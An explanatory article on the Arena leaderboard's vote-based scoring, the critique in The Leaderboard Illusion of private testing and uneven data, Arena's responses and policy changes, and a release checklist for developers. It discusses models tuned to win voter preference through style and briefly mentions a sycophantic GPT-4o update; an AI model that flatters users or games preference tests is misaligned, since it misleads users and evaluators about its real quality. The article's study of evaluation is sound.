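Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets anyone enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. It scores each AI model by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. The prompts are new and come from real people, and there are far more votes than most developers could afford to collect.

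The votes measure which response visitors to the site like better when they read it. Voters choose their own prompts and don't have to check any facts. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though it sells annotation and so has a financial interest in the matter.

Style also affects which responses people prefer, so Arena can adjust its scores for length, headers, bold text and lists by adding them to the regression. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for emoji and a positive tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. Meta had tuned that version for human preference, and Arena said in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

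Tuning for the leaderboard is one of the concerns of Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, who examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the site. They made three main objections:

- *Private testing.* Companies could test several unreleased versions and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 before Llama 4.
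- *Unequal data.* Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the test prompts, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little for other tasks.
- *Unannounced removals.* The site had effectively stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. With too few comparisons linking old models to new ones, the scores become unreliable.

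Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to show that private testing could raise a score by luck. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that its rules on testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It noted that the two copies' intervals overlapped, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. It also estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink as new votes came in. Willison complained that Arena's first replies on social media hadn't addressed companies publishing only their best result.

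Arena's estimate is plausible for identical models. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but these depended on how much the simulated versions differed. Their paper's figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions but only about 50 from 20.

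When a company privately tests several versions of a model and picks the one voters like best, new votes on that version correct for a lucky score but not for an advantage in style. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument is reasonable if voters' preferences match what users need, but if voters reward confident formatting, private testing helps a company find the version that gains the most from it.

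Arena has since adopted some of the suggested changes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 Arena began weighting comparisons to correct for how often each model appears. In September 2025 it started removing votes from people with anomalous voting patterns, and labelling scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It now keeps a public list of retired models. But under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies can still test several unreleased versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for all such scores to be published.

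The site also uses signals other than votes. Its leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, tracks what people do with an agent's work, such as whether they download the files it made or have to ask again. A pleasant style may influence these actions less than it influences votes.

A public arena gives developers a useful outside check on a tuned model, but it is a poor substitute for a blind test. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so it can easily miss a small improvement over the previous version. Arena's voters may also want different things than the developer's users do.

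### A release checklist

People can prefer a model that is less accurate or less safe, so a preference test should be only one of several conditions for release. The developer should set the limits for each condition before seeing any results.

| Test | Condition for release | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, on harmful prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous | Unsafe replies and needless refusals both stay within their limits | Don't release it, whatever its win rate |
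| Accuracy, on questions with known answers and in the blind test | No loss beyond the limit | Go back to an earlier checkpoint or add a reward for correctness |
| Regression, on each ability users rely on | No single loss beyond the limit | Restore the ability, or release only for uses that don't need it |
| Human preference | The whole interval is above 50% | Keep the current model or run a larger test on new prompts |
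| Length and style | People still prefer it when responses are similar in length | Shorten the responses and test again |

A small safety test can't rule out rare failures. If a model gives no unsafe replies to 300 harmful prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for mild insults but not for instructions that could get someone killed, so the most serious categories need many more prompts.

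Regression tests can also be too small. Chang and colleagues report that Rufus-Air's score on Seal-0, a web-search test, fell from 54.0 to 51.4 after RLHF. The test has 111 questions, so the drop is about three questions and could easily be chance. A developer whose users depend on web search should run a larger test before deciding. Comparing the final model with the one already in use also helps, because eight stages that each lose one point could lose eight in total.

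The developer should read the pairs of responses on which people and AI judges disagree. If the AI judges prefer longer or more heavily formatted responses, the developer should rely on the human result. If people prefer an answer that fails a reliable check, such as a program that doesn't pass its tests, the developer should rely on the check instead.

Some conflicts don't show up in any of the scores. For example, expert testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. When testers are uneasy, the developer should delay the release, ask them for examples and build a test from those examples. If the new test confirms the problem, the model should fail even if it wins the preference test.
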